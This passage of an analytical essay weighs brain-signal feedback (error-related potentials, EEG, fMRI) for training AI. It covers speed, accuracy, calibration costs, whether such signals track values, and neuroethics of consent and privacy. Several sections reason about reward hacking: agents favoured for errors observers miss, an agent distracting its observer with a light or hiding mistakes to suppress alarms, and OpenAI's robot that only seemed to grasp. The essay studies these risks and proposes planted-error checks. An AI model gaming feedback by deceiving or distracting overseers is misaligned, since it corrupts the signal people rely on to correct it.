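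The claim about speed is also weak. At 1.5 seconds per move, workers pressed the key an average of 364 milliseconds after a correct move and 539 after a wrong one. The decoder needed 800 milliseconds of EEG, so a key press would have reached the agent first. At half a second per move, the average press came about 200 milliseconds after a move, so many presses were probably late reactions to the previous move. EEG would also have had trouble at that speed, because each recording would have overlapped with the next move.

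Comfort fell as the maze got faster, which is good evidence that rapid labelling is unpleasant. But Xu and colleagues don't report comfort ratings from the people who wore the cap. Poole and Lee consider it unsettled whether brain signals provide faster and more consistent feedback than explicit methods.

### What the cap and the calibration cost

An ErrP takes no effort to produce, but the person still has to watch, and Poole and Lee note that some degree of focus is always necessary. The brain signal saves the person the work of reporting a judgement, which is a small part of the work when the judgement is a simple yes or no.

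A brain-signal decoder also takes work to set up. In the Berlin experiment, the researchers filled 64 electrodes with gel, and training the decoder took five to ten minutes after the 140 ratings. The algorithm that learned from explicit ratings needed only 25 to 30 per search. A person would therefore have to use the decoder for about five searches before it saved as many ratings as its training required. This estimate favors the decoder, because the first 140 ratings had already shown which setting the person preferred.

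More feedback can also mean less information if each piece is unreliable. Suppose a person presses a button to judge an action, and the press is right 95% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed for people's choices. A decoder that is right 80% of the time reads the person's reactions to five repetitions of the same action, and the machine goes with the majority. If the decoder's mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

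10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five readings are right. Five brain readings together are therefore about as reliable as one button press. The number of readings needed to match one press rises quickly as the decoder becomes less accurate.

| Decoder accuracy | Majority of three | Majority of five | Readings needed for about 94% |
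|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 5 |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 13 |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | About 60 |

Suppose calibration takes half of a one-hour session and the machine then acts every 1.5 seconds. The remaining 30 minutes produce 1,200 readings, or 240 groups of five. A person could give 240 answers in the same hour by pressing a button every 15 seconds. Without calibration, the session would produce at most 480 groups, equivalent to one press every 7.5 seconds. The person who taught OpenAI's simulated robot to do a backflip answered more often than that.

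These figures overstate the brain signal's accuracy, because they assume that only the decoder makes mistakes. If the person misjudges one action in twenty, and makes the same mistake each time that action is repeated, the button press is still right 95% of the time. But the accuracy of the majority of five readings falls to 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06, or about 90%. More readings would bring it closer to 95%, but not above it. The calculation also assumes that the action is repeated, which is realistic for a robot arm but not for an answer that someone reads once.

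### When a button is not an option

Explicit feedback is less practical when the person can't press a button or would have to interrupt something important to do so. A driver, for example, shouldn't rate every turn that an automatic system makes. When a person shows a robot how to do a job, their hands are busy. Poole and Lee suggest that brain signals could mark the parts of the demonstration the person thinks went badly, so that the robot could avoid copying them. The person could instead give explicit feedback by reviewing a recording afterwards, but that takes more time and depends on their memory.

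People who can't speak or move have the most to gain from implicit feedback. Some of them can still give explicit feedback, for instance with an EEG speller, but spelling out an answer is slow. An error-related potential (ErrP) could therefore be a useful supplement when a machine acts every few seconds.

Calibration is especially hard for users who can't answer questions. Researchers can train a decoder to detect errors without asking the person anything, by giving them a known goal and making the machine go wrong on purpose. That method doesn't work for preferences. The Berlin researchers could label a grasp as a match only because the person had rated it. A preference decoder for someone who can't answer would have to be trained on other people's data, and decoders often lose accuracy on a new person.

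### When brain data are worth collecting

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways neuroscience could make AI safer, says that brain data would help if they were cheaper to collect than behavioural data providing the same information, or if they carried information that behaviour can't show.

Brain data are rarely easy to collect today. They could be if the person were already wearing the sensors for another reason and the decoder kept working from day to day. *Neuroadaptive haptics* notes that EEG equipment is becoming smaller and wireless, and that manufacturers are beginning to build it into virtual reality headsets. That would remove much of the inconvenience of the cap, but the system would still need calibration and the person's attention.

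Donoso concedes that text and other records of behaviour are cheaper and simpler to use than brain data, but argues that brain data could provide information they lack. Donoso reasons that because every voluntary action originates in brain activity, a complete record of the brain would contain everything that the person's actions reveal, and more. Real recordings capture only a small part of brain activity, but Donoso hypothesises that this part includes some information that never shows up in behaviour.

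Neural recordings could plausibly contain information that explicit feedback misses, but that isn't enough to show that they would help. The EEG in *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, for example, was informative but didn't improve existing reward models. The decoder has to recover the extra information, the AI system has to need it, and it has to be unavailable from a better question. If a yes-or-no button misses how strongly people feel, a scale from one to ten may capture it with almost no extra effort.

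A fair test would give two groups the same total time, including any time spent fitting the cap and calibrating the decoder. One group would spend all of it answering the best questions the researchers could devise, and the other would supply brain signals. The researchers would then compare how well the resulting machines did what people in each group had asked for.

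## Whether the signal expresses what people value

A machine that does what people ask may still fail to give them what they value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers working to align AI with human values rarely define values, and usually assume that an AI system can learn them by observing behaviour. Supporters of neural feedback would observe the brain as well, but that doesn't settle what the system should learn. A workable definition is that people value what they would still endorse after learning the relevant facts and having time to think. A reaction half a second after an event may be evidence of what someone values in this sense, but it could also come from surprise or a passing temptation.

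### The argument from unfiltered valuation

Donoso argues that ratings capture only part of how people value things, and describes brain data as an "automatic and unfiltered product of human cognition". The argument for training AI on such data runs roughly as follows:

1. The brain evaluates things before the person speaks or acts.
2. This evaluation is harder to fake than a rating.
3. It is less filtered by politeness, self-presentation and the difficulty of finding words.
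4. It is therefore closer to what the person wants.

Donoso cites brain imaging as support. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, seems to represent the value of very different kinds of goods on a common scale. The ventral striatum helps drive effort even in response to cues that people don't consciously perceive.

Mineault and colleagues expect brain data to help most where people find labelling difficult, as with moral judgements, or can't explain how they do something, such as avoiding an accident. They also mention cases where a person's inner state doesn't match their behaviour. For example, a rater might approve an answer because it sounds expert while privately doubting it.

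*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a meeting of 16 researchers and specialists who considered, among other ideas, measuring well-being across humanity and using it as a reward for AI. A commenter on the summary suggested that coarse signals of disgust or fear, collected from many people, might be more trustworthy than the feedback AI models now give each other, and that a watch that measures skin response might be enough to collect them.

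### Brain activity that forecast strangers' choices

The best evidence for the argument comes from brain scans that forecast the choices of people who were not scanned. In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025) used functional MRI data from 37 people who had decided whether to fund crowdfunding projects and 40 who had decided whether to watch videos. They then gave the crowdfunding choices to 2,956 internet users and the video choices to 992. The table shows how much of the variation in items' online popularity each kind of laboratory data explained.

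| Forecast based on | Crowdfunding | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' choices | 10% | 0.5% |
| Volunteers' brain activity | 25% | 22% |
| Both | 31% | 23% |

Activity in the volunteers' nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, significantly forecast the internet users' choices in both experiments, while the volunteers' own choices did so in neither. This activity also forecast the choices of people unlike the volunteers. It explained 23% of the variation among the quarter of crowdfunding users who differed most from the volunteers in age, sex and similar respects, and 21% among the most similar quarter. The volunteers' choices explained 8% and 19%, respectively.

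Genevsky and colleagues explain this by splitting the value U that a person places on an option into two parts:

U = V_shared + V_individual

The early emotional response in the nucleus accumbens may mostly reflect the part of a person's valuation that other people share. By the time the person chooses, they have added individual considerations, which don't carry over to other people. This could matter for AI because the people who label training data are unlikely to be representative of the people who use the product.

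However, the same explanation means that the signal is of limited use to a household robot, which needs to learn what its owner wants, including preferences that other people don't share. Activity in the nucleus accumbens mostly doesn't reflect those preferences. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted the volunteers' own choices but not the internet users'. The nucleus accumbens also lies too deep for EEG to measure well, although *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* lists EEG studies that predicted the popularity of television content, YouTube videos and film trailers.

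A more basic limit is that the forecasts were about what people chose, not whether they were glad of it later. People click on many videos they later regret watching, and an AI system that maximised this signal might become very good at attracting clicks even to those videos.

### Faking and filtering

Good evidence shows that brains evaluate things early, but early signals aren't necessarily more accurate than what people say. Galli, Angelucci and colleagues (2021), in *Early EEG responses to pre-electoral survey items reflect political attitudes*, compared early brain signals with stated opinions before the 2019 European election in Italy. They recorded EEG while people read political statements and said whether they agreed, and later learned how 69 of them had voted. The N400, a dip in the EEG that tends to follow a word that fits badly, was larger when an economic statement contradicted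 the voter's side. Statements about culture or the political establishment didn't have this effect.

People's stated agreement seemed to predict their votes at least as well as the N400 did. Combining the two predicted votes better than either alone, and avoided 59% of the mistakes made by always guessing the more common vote. The N400's contribution is probably overstated, because Galli and colleagues used the topic and electrode with the clearest effect. They also gave participants an Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from reaction times rather than deliberate answers, and it did not predict the vote. The experiment supports using brain signals to supplement what people say, but it doesn't suggest that the signals are more accurate.

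There is less evidence that brain signals are hard to fake. Kim describes ErrPs as automatic and involuntary but does not test whether observers could hide or exaggerate them. People can influence related signals; Donoso cites evidence that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex changes with self-control. If a system treats the absence of an ErrP as approval, faking approval may be easy, since an annotator who wants to finish the session can stop paying attention.

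A brain may contain far more information about values than a rating does, but current wearable equipment captures little of it. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that speech conveys about 39 bits per second and many other behaviours at most about 10. Among the brain-reading results they collected, an EEG speller reached 1.3 bits per second and an fNIRS system 0.08. Some EEG systems reach higher rates by having people look at flickering targets, but they consider these systems less relevant to training AI.

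Even a clear error signal may not show what the observer wants. *Error monitoring and performance in human-AI teams* describes an experiment in which people either worked with an algorithm or competed against it. In both groups, brain responses tracked the algorithm's errors. People usually benefit from a rival's mistake, so the response seems to have marked the action as wrong for the task, whether or not the observer welcomed it.

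In the most direct attempt to teach a model values from brain data, researchers fine-tuned language models on functional MRI recordings of people making moral decisions. Mineault and colleagues report that this had no benefit, possibly because the researchers had too little data. Some of what people value may also be undesirable in an AI system. An essay in The Transmitter that supports using neuroscience to make AI safer warns against assuming that everything about humans is safe to copy.

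### Quick reactions and considered judgements

People often want something at first that they would reject on reflection. *Developmental Changes in Food Perception and Preference* tracked people's mouse movements as they chose between foods. Taste began to affect the movement after about 899 milliseconds and health after about 1,044. People resisted temptation in only about a third of the choices that tested their self-control, and took longer when they succeeded. *Focusing on Future Consequences Enhances Self-Controlled Dietary Choices* explains that taste is an immediate reward, while health is a more abstract, long-term goal that the brain processes more slowly.

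These experiments measured hand movements, so they don't show when taste and health appear in an EEG. The idea that early brain signals would favour tempting AI outputs over good ones is a further inference. But the risk is easy to see when someone asks a chatbot whether their business plan is sound. They may react badly to an accurate answer and well to a flattering one, then be grateful for the accurate one a month later.

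A defender can reply that brain activity continues after the first reaction. Donoso would record several regions, including some involved in self-control and reasoning, so that the system could take account of second thoughts. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up part of the original argument, which was that the brain signal is appealing because it comes before deliberation can filter it. A recording that includes deliberation may be closer to what people value, but it has less advantage over asking them.

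Quick reactions may also be the right thing to measure in some cases. If a robot arm passes so close to someone's face that they flinch, it should stay farther away, even if they decide on reflection that they were never in danger. Quick reactions are much less suitable for judging advice, news and anything else whose value depends on its later effects.

### Better actions that look wrong

Surprise can set off a brain response much like the response to an error, so an agent may lose reward for an unusual action that works better than the expected one. In *Slip or fallacy?*, Albrecht and Bellebaum (2023) interpret their earlier experiments as evidence that people process observed actions mainly by how expected they are rather than whether they are correct. Their new study used videos of pianists who sometimes hit the wrong key. The pianists' brain responses differed between small and large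 errors, but the responses of people watching them did not. If the same is true when people watch machines, an agent trained on observers' error-related potentials might be penalized about as much for a slightly clumsy movement as for a dangerous one.

Surprise could lead an agent to prefer a worse method. Suppose a robot's familiar method succeeds 80% of the time and a new one succeeds 95% of the time. The decoder detects every failure and also raises a false alarm after 10% of the familiar method's successes, so that method triggers alarms on 28% of attempts (20% + 0.1 × 80%). If the new method's successes surprise the observer enough to cause false alarms 30% of the time, it triggers alarms on 33.5% of attempts (5% + 0.3 × 95%), and an agent trained to avoid alarms would choose the familiar method.

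The problem may fade as the observer gets used to the new method. Once the method's successes cause false alarms only 10% of the time, its overall alarm rate falls to 14.5%. But the robot has to keep trying the method until then, and an agent that quickly drops penalised actions won't. The designer could make the robot explore more, or have it announce what it is about to do. An announcement would reduce the surprise but require the observer to listen.

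### Errors that nobody notices

An error that the observer doesn't notice usually earns the same reward as a correct action. This can make a worse method look better if its errors are harder to see. Suppose method A errs 10% of the time and observers notice 90% of its errors, while method B errs 20% of the time and observers notice 30%. The decoder detects every noticed error and raises a false alarm after 10% of correct actions. If the agent receives −1 when there is an alarm and +1 otherwise, method B earns a higher average reward than method A, even though it errs twice as often.

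| In 1,000 actions | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 200 |
| Noticed errors | 90 | 60 |
| Unnoticed errors | 10 | 140 |
| False alarms | 90 | 80 |
| Total alarms | 180 (18%) | 140 (14%) |
| Average reward from the decoder | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Average reward if every error counted | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Method B makes twice as many errors but earns more reward. With these figures, B earns more whenever observers notice fewer than half of its errors. For simplicity, the table counts no alarms from unnoticed errors. If those errors caused alarms as often as correct actions do, the rates would be 18.1% and 15.4%, and B would still earn more reward.

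A better decoder wouldn't solve this. Even with no false alarms, A would trigger alarms on 9% of its actions and B on 6%. More data would average out the decoder's random mistakes, but the missing alarms depend on the method, so the agent would only become more certain that B is better.

The numbers are invented, but people do miss errors. Volunteers in the cursor experiment by Millán's group often missed them even while looking for them. The problem is likely to be worst when an AI produces more than people can check, as with a long computer program. A reviewer may notice a spelling mistake in a comment and miss a security flaw in the code.

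The brain might detect errors that the person doesn't consciously notice. *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* describes this as the prevailing view for about a decade, at least for people's own mistakes. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found that the early error-related negativity (ERN) was equally large after mistakes people reported and mistakes they didn't notice. If the same were true of a machine's mistakes, a decoder could find errors that people's ratings would miss.

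Later evidence is less encouraging. *Error awareness and the insula* cites studies in which the ERN was smaller when people were less likely to notice the error, and the error positivity (Pe), which follows the ERN, seems to depend on noticing. *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* describes the evidence on the ERN as mixed. These studies also involved people's own actions, where the brain may be able to compare the movement it planned with the one it made. Someone reading code written by a machine has no planned movement to compare, so if they don't know enough to recognise a flaw, their brain probably won't detect it.

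People can sometimes tell that something is wrong without knowing what would be right. *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* (Dumsky, Maier and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a task that hid the target, so people could recognise some of their errors without knowing the correct response. Such errors produce a Pe but no ERN. By analogy, a reader might see that two steps of a proof contradict each other without knowing which is false. A decoder that relied on the ERN could miss an error that the reader could easily report.

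### Rewarding a quiet brain

An agent rewarded for the absence of ErrPs can increase its reward by making fewer errors or by making them harder to notice. Suppose method A's agent flashes a light that distracts the observer, who then notices only 40% of its errors instead of 90%. Its alarm rate falls from 18% to 13%. To get the same reduction by making fewer errors, the agent would have to cut its error rate from 10% to 3.75%. If using the light is easier to learn than the task, the agent will probably learn it first. It doesn't need to understand brains or intend to deceive, because it only has to repeat whatever was followed by fewer alarms.

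An agent could also hide its mistakes, or make so many that the observer comes to expect them. It is unclear how well making frequent mistakes would work. ErrPs were smaller in some experiments with frequent errors, but *Differences in Characteristics of Error-Related Potentials Between Individuals With Spinal Cord Injury* found no significant change in their size when errors were more common.

The agents in the live experiments described earlier had no obvious way to distract their observers or hide their errors, so this objection rests on reasoning rather than observation. The closest observed case, OpenAI's robot that only seemed to be grasping an object, involved explicit feedback.

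Signals of value create the opposite incentive, to excite the brain. Donoso notes that the ventral striatum also drives novelty-seeking, so an agent rewarded for activity there might learn to produce novelty. Donoso suggests recording related signals, such as novelty and effort, to control for them, and training the reward model to predict people's ratings as well as their brain activity. Both steps would make the reward harder to exploit, but only through the influences that researchers thought to measure.

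An engineer using ErrPs could test the observer by planting errors at random moments. If the decoder detects 90% of them at first but only 40% after the agent starts flashing its light, a missing ErrP no longer counts as approval, and the system can withhold the reward. The agent must not be able to tell planted errors from its own, and the planted errors must be about as hard to notice as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange if nobody knows what the real ones look like.

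The Effective Altruism Forum post *brain computer interfaces and brain organoids in ai* argues that it is bad to let unaligned AI systems access people's neural states. It also argues that the main difficulty in alignment is directing an AI system's thinking towards any chosen goal, rather than getting it to understand human values. If so, even a perfect signal of value would leave the main problem unsolved. Donoso's claim is narrower, however. Developers already train models on ratings, and brain data could be useful if it made that training somewhat more accurate.

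### Comparing brain signals with ratings

Most of these objections also apply to explicit ratings, but often less strongly because a rater can wait, investigate and change their mind. The table compares the two and lists experiments that would test each objection.

| Objection | Does it apply to ratings? | Possible experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A quick reaction may differ from a considered judgement | Yes, if people rate quickly | Record EEG and quick ratings of an AI system's advice, then ask people a month later how good it was and see which predicted their answer better |
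| A surprising but better action may lose reward | Partly, since raters can wait for the result | Have a robot switch to an unusual method that works better, and compare how an ErrP and a button press reward it over repeated viewings |
| Unnoticed errors earn full reward | Yes, unless raters check the work | Plant errors that range from obvious to nearly invisible, and test whether a decoder finds any that people don't report |
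| The agent may hide errors or distract the observer | Yes | Give a live agent a harmless distraction, such as a light, and see whether alarms fall while its real error rate stays the same or rises |

Researchers could adapt the design of *Human or not human?* for the experiment on unnoticed errors. In that study, people supervised either an automated system or another person at two levels of difficulty while researchers recorded their EEG. Adding more levels of difficulty would show how quickly the EEG response weakens as errors become harder to see. The experiment would also need a group with the time and tools to check the machine's work before rating it. If checking reveals many errors that neither EEG nor quick ratings detect, the money for brain recordings would be better spent on checking.

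## The ethics of monitoring brains to train machines

Developers would need a right to collect a brain signal even if it reflected what people value. An annotator can leave a rating blank or make it more generous than they think the answer deserves, but can't decide whether a wrong answer triggers an ErrP. Most of the debate about such recordings draws on the ideas of mental privacy and cognitive liberty.

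### Mental privacy and cognitive liberty

Ordinary privacy depends on choosing what to disclose, such as what to put on a website or who gets your phone number. In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, Ienca and Andorno (2017) argue that brain recordings bypass this choice, because nothing separates the activity a person would share from the activity they would keep to themselves. They propose a right to mental privacy, which would protect people from illegitimate access to information about their brains and from its uncontrolled spread. The right would cover brain activity itself as well as stored data, including signals outside voluntary control such as the ErrP.

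Cognitive liberty is a broader idea, which *On Neurorights* traces to the early 2000s. Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, describes it in Nautilus' *Will Neurotech Force Us to Update Human Rights?* (2022) as a right to think freely and to have self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. It includes mental privacy, but also a right to use the technology. In Duke Law Magazine's *Q&A*, she says people should be able to access their own brain activity and to enhance or change it. A ban on neural feedback would therefore protect cognitive liberty but also restrict it, since some people may want to guide a machine this way.

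Opinions differ on whether brain data may ever be collected without consent. Ienca and Andorno quote Paul Root Wolpe's view that the skull should be "a domain of absolute privacy", even against a court order. Ienca and Andorno themselves think a court might sometimes be justified in ordering a brain scan of someone suspected of a serious crime, but worry that this could amount to forced self-incrimination. Farahany would allow only narrow legal exceptions, each for a specific purpose important enough to justify the intrusion. Training a robot or a chatbot does not fall under any of these exceptions, so it requires the person's consent on all of these views.

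### Consenting to involuntary reactions

A person can consent to a recording session, to the use of each reaction, or to whatever someone later infers from the recording. Consent to a session is fairly simple, as long as the person knows what the decoder looks for and can take off the cap. Consent to the use of each reaction is much harder, because an ErrP comes within about half a second of an event the person may not have expected.

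People often consent to procedures whose results they can't control. A patient who gives a blood sample can't withhold their cholesterol level, but their consent is valid if they know what the laboratory will test for. By the same reasoning, an annotator can validly consent to an hour of brain monitoring if they know it will be used to detect their responses to errors.

Designers can also give people some control during the session. The Future of Privacy Forum (2021) recommends on/off controls for brain-computer interfaces, including physical switches where practical. An annotator could then stop the recording before reading a private message. The device could also hold its readings for ten seconds before passing them on, with a button to discard them. The button would have to discard everything from those ten seconds, because people can't feel an ErrP and wouldn't know which reading to remove.

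These measures don't solve the problem of later inferences. Future discoveries could make new signals readable in existing brain recordings, which Donoso counts as an advantage of this kind of data. But someone may then extract information about the person recorded that no consent form could have described. The comparison with a blood sample supports this objection, since agreeing to a cholesterol test isn't agreeing to a genetic test on the leftover blood.

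Many people accept open-ended use when the purpose is medical research. In *Open sharing of data at a Canadian neuroscience institute*, Addis, Glube and colleagues (2026) examined 33 studies at a research institute in a geriatric hospital. Over 98% of the 2,912 participants asked agreed to let researchers share their data for unspecified future use. They had already volunteered for research, though, and might have answered a technology company differently.

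Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar* describes a more sceptical jury of 20 members of the public, which the UK's data protection regulator commissioned in 2026. The jurors found standard terms and conditions too complex for informed consent. They wanted companies to ask people to opt in and to explain any secondary uses of the data in plain language. The jury was too small to represent the country, but its demands suit data that people produce involuntarily. People can still validly consent to a specific use of reactions they can't control, but that lack of control makes a vague request for "research and product improvement" hard to defend.

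### What else a recording reveals

A brain recording made to detect errors may also identify the person. Ienca and Andorno describe an experiment in which 45 volunteers read 75 acronyms, such as FBI and DVD, while researchers recorded their brain responses. A computer then identified the volunteers from these responses with 94% accuracy. Picking a stranger out of a large database would be much harder, because a system that wrongly matched 1% of people would produce about 100 false matches in a search through 10,000. The risk is greater when the search covers only a small, known group, such as an employer's staff.

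Removing names may give weak protection. Mass General Brigham's *Protecting brain data* notes that brain data are often harder to anonymize than other health information. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a headband company that trains a model on its customers' brain recordings and a public archive of recordings from epilepsy patients. The company might be able to work out that one of its customers is in the archive. Researchers have shown that such attacks can work on some brain-imaging models and EEG classifiers, but they have not yet shown this for brain foundation models, which learn general patterns from very large collections of brain recordings.

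Brain recordings might also reveal that an annotator is ill. Hanley and colleagues report that one brain foundation model needed only five examples to learn to detect early-stage Alzheimer's disease. Recordings from annotators would probably be noisier than clinical ones, so the same method might fail on them. If it worked, the developer would have to decide whether to tell an annotator about a disease they had never asked to be tested for. Ienca and Andorno point out that international declarations on genetics recognise a right not to know such things about oneself.

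The recording also shows how people react to what they read. An 80% accurate decoder gives only weak evidence about a single reaction, but a developer can learn more about the annotator by averaging over several, just as an agent can learn from a poor decoder. Suppose an annotator reads eleven answers that take the same side on immigration and reacts to each in the same way. If the decoder's mistakes are independent, the majority of its readings will be right about 99% of the time.

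People who know their brain activity is being monitored may try to control their reactions. Hanley and colleagues argue that the freedom to think and feel without judgement depends on some confidence that inner states stay private. An annotator who lacks that confidence may suppress a reaction by looking away from a sensitive answer, which would also make the feedback less useful.

Farahany says she would like all brain data to stay on the device, which would then overwrite them. Error detection is well suited to this because the device needs to send only the probability of an error for each action the machine takes. An hour of EEG from 61 electrodes, at 500 samples a second, contains about 110 million voltages. If the machine acts every 1.5 seconds, the device would send 2,400 probabilities, which nobody could later use to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease.

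The probabilities would still show how the annotator reacted to each answer about immigration. A developer could avoid this by receiving only totals across many annotators, which would be enough for a chatbot that has to suit everyone but not for a household robot that has to learn what its owner likes. Deleting the raw data would also prevent researchers from using them to check whether the decoder worked badly for some people. Farahany herself sees great value in sharing brain data with scientists, since about 55 million people have dementia. A reasonable compromise is to delete the recordings by default and ask separately for permission to keep them for medical research.

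### The annotator's choice

Annotators may find a headset hard to refuse, even if their employer never threatens them, if they notice that those who wear one get more work. Stanford Law School's *Who owns digital thoughts* (2026) warns that treating neural data mainly as a transferable asset could make handing it over a normal condition of employment.

Defenders can reply that adults accept dangerous or closely monitored jobs for pay, and that a ban would take away an option that some would choose. Someone with a painful wrist, for example, might prefer wearing a headset to pressing a key thousands of times. This is a good argument against a complete ban, but it assumes that the annotator has a real alternative. The employer could provide one by offering the same work at the same pay with a button instead of a headset. Employers would find it hard to argue that this is impractical, because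 no experiment has yet shown that brain signals train a machine better than the best explicit feedback collected in the same time.

Even an annotator who freely agrees to give feedback may not have agreed to the monitoring that comes with it. Errors planted to check the feedback, for instance, also measure the annotator's attention. If the decoder detects 90% of an annotator's reactions to planted errors in the morning and 60% in the afternoon, the system should give less weight to the afternoon's feedback. But a manager could use the same figures to cut the annotator's pay, even though a loose electrode might have caused the drop. Farahany says that some workplaces already monitor brain activity for attention and fatigue.

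The employer could withhold these scores from managers and let annotators see their own. This protection would be much stronger if the scores never left the device, because a promise not to look at them gives less protection to someone who can't check it and needs the job.

### Provoking a reaction

A machine can prompt reactions as well as wait for them. Krol and Zander (2019), in *Cognitive and Affective Probing for Neuroergonomics*, use the term "cognitive probe" for something a computer does, or makes use of, to learn from a person's brain response to it. For example, a computer could learn which notifications increase its user's workload and hold them back when the user is busy. They also describe an imaginary book that uses a reader's brain activity to learn which character the reader likes best, then rewrites the passages that follow to change how the reader experiences the story.

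Probing with informative moves can make training much more efficient, because the person has to watch fewer of them. A system trying to infer which corner a person wants a cursor to reach learns more from a move that is right for half the corners than from one that is right for all of them.

But a probe can also concern something the person never agreed to reveal. Eleven readings on each of 20 topics would take 220 probes, or 9 to 15 minutes at the robot arm's pace. In practice the results would be much less reliable, because the response doesn't track every kind of attitude. In the Italian election study, for example, the N400 tracked only economic attitudes. Still, a chatbot could spread its probes over months of ordinary conversation.

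Krol and Zander point out that probes can be hidden and that people may be unable to suppress their brain responses. People also probe each other in ordinary life. A salesperson mentions a price and watches the customer's face, and websites test different designs on visitors without telling them. But the customer can usually tell that the salesperson is watching, and can try to keep a straight face. Krol and Zander call for full disclosure and informed consent, and argue that employees should control all access to their individual responses and to any profile built from them.

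A workable limit is to allow only probes that serve the task the person agreed to. A robot could try two routes around a wine glass to learn which its owner prefers, but a chatbot helping with a tax return would not be allowed to mention an illness to see how the user reacts. The boundary will sometimes be unclear, especially for a general assistant, since almost any fact about the user could count as helpful.

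Keeping the data on the device doesn't prevent manipulation, because the book could rewrite itself without sending any brain data to its publisher. For this reason, *Governing neuro-AI*, a September 2026 statement by the Ethics Advice Mechanism, which advises the European Commission on ethics, argues that protecting individuals' data is too narrow an aim. The group is concerned about systems that could infer a person's mental state, adapt to it and shape their thinking through continuous feedback, though it acknowledges that many of these abilities are unevenly developed. An agent that learned to distract its observer would need only a simple version of this feedback loop.

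### Withdrawing after a model has been trained

An annotator who withdraws may want the developer to stop recording, delete the stored data, or remove what the trained model learned from that data. The developer can stop recording at once and delete its files fairly easily. Removing the data's influence on a model is much harder, as Mediafax's *Dispozitivele care monitorizează creierul sunt folosite pentru antrenarea AI, fără știrea utilizatorilor* notes in its account of Science's investigation into consumer headsets.

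Removing a person's influence after they withdraw is harder with neural feedback because it can affect several systems. The recording trains a decoder, whose output may train a reward model, which in turn trains a robot or chatbot. Deleting the recording leaves all of these unchanged. To remove the person's influence with certainty, the developer would have to retrain each of them without that person's data. If 1,000 people contribute and 1% withdraw each month, retraining after every request would take ten rounds a month. The developer could batch the requests monthly, but even that would be too expensive for a large model.

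A developer can reply that one person among thousands has very little influence on the trained model, and that someone who gives explicit ratings can't withdraw those from it either. This is mostly right for a chatbot trained on many people's combined feedback, but less convincing for a brain foundation model trained on raw recordings. Hanley and colleagues think such a model may well memorise parts of its training data, as language models do, although it is unclear whether anyone could extract them.

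Honest consent would therefore include a deadline for keeping a recording out of training. For instance, the developer could wait 30 days before training on a recording and delete it if the annotator withdrew in that time. An annotator who withdrew later could still stop giving feedback and have the stored recording deleted, but would know from the start that this would not undo the recording's effect on the model.

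Withdrawing from a study can also have serious consequences for the participant. Antena 3's *Ale cui sunt gândurile tale?* describes J. Galen Buckwalter, who is almost completely paralysed from the chest down. In 2024, surgeons implanted six chips in his brain for a university study. He later wanted to use recordings of his brain activity in a song, but a lead researcher told him he couldn't have them. A new consent form from the university stated that the data would no longer belong to him. If he had been excluded for refusing to sign, the study's rules would have required another operation to remove the chips. Someone wearing an EEG cap can leave much more easily, but a person who relies on a brain-controlled robot arm may also have a lot to lose by refusing new terms.

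### Whose reactions count

A system that learns from many people will give more weight to those whose brains are easier to decode. Hanley and colleagues note that hair and poor contact with the scalp can degrade the signal from wearable sensors. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste report in *Mental privacy* that the accuracy of consumer headsets varies considerably between people.

The effect can be large. Suppose the decoder is right 85% of the time for group A and 60% of the time for group B. Random errors multiply the average reward by 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate. This factor is 0.7 for group A and 0.2 for group B. Suppose also that the groups want opposite things and that only a quarter of annotators belong to group A.

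| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators | 25% | 75% |
| Decoder accuracy | 85% | 60% |
| Strength of each person's signal | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Total influence | 0.175 | 0.150 |

The machine would learn to do what group A wants, against the wishes of three-quarters of the annotators. The developer could correct this by dividing each group's rewards by its factor, but would need to know how accurate the decoder was for each group. Group B's rewards would still be much noisier, so the developer would need about 12 times as many readings from each person in group B to learn their preferences equally well. Excluding people with poor signals would be cheaper, but would give them no influence.

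Explicit ratings have a similar problem, since annotators rarely represent all users. Hair type doesn't affect how well a rating button works, although some people can't press one. Activity in the nucleus accumbens might help make the signals more representative, but it seems to reflect what people have in common, so it can't replace a group's missing signals when that group disagrees with the people recorded.

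### People who cannot speak or move

People who can't press a button have the strongest claim to this technology. Ienca and Andorno expect brain decoders to help people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, to communicate again. Error signals have already improved spelling systems for people with severe motor disabilities, and could let a robot arm learn how its user likes it to move. A strict ban could harm these users more than the loss of privacy would.

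Users who can't move would find it hardest to object, because they can't take off the cap and may depend on the company or laboratory that supplies it. The system must not treat a missing ErrP as permission to go on recording, because the user may not have understood the question or may have been thinking of something else. It should ask for a deliberate answer, such as an eye movement, and repeat the question from time to time. If the user can't answer deliberately, someone who represents their interests has to decide.

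The benefit to the user justifies recording only the brain activity that the user's own device needs. A company can make a robot arm that learns from its owner's reactions without using those reactions to train its other products. If the arm works only for people who agree to both uses, their consent to the second isn't really voluntary.

### Are brain data special?

Most of these concerns also apply to other kinds of data. Webcam footage can reveal boredom, and a person's writing can reveal their politics. People therefore disagree about whether brain recordings need their own rules.

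Farahany, quoted in SoylentNews (2026), calls data about what people think and feel the most intimate of all. Ienca and Andorno argue that brain data can't easily be separated from the mental activity that produced them, and that people can't filter them. The British jurors reached a strong consensus that brain data are fundamentally different from other data because they capture thoughts and intentions that people can't fully control.

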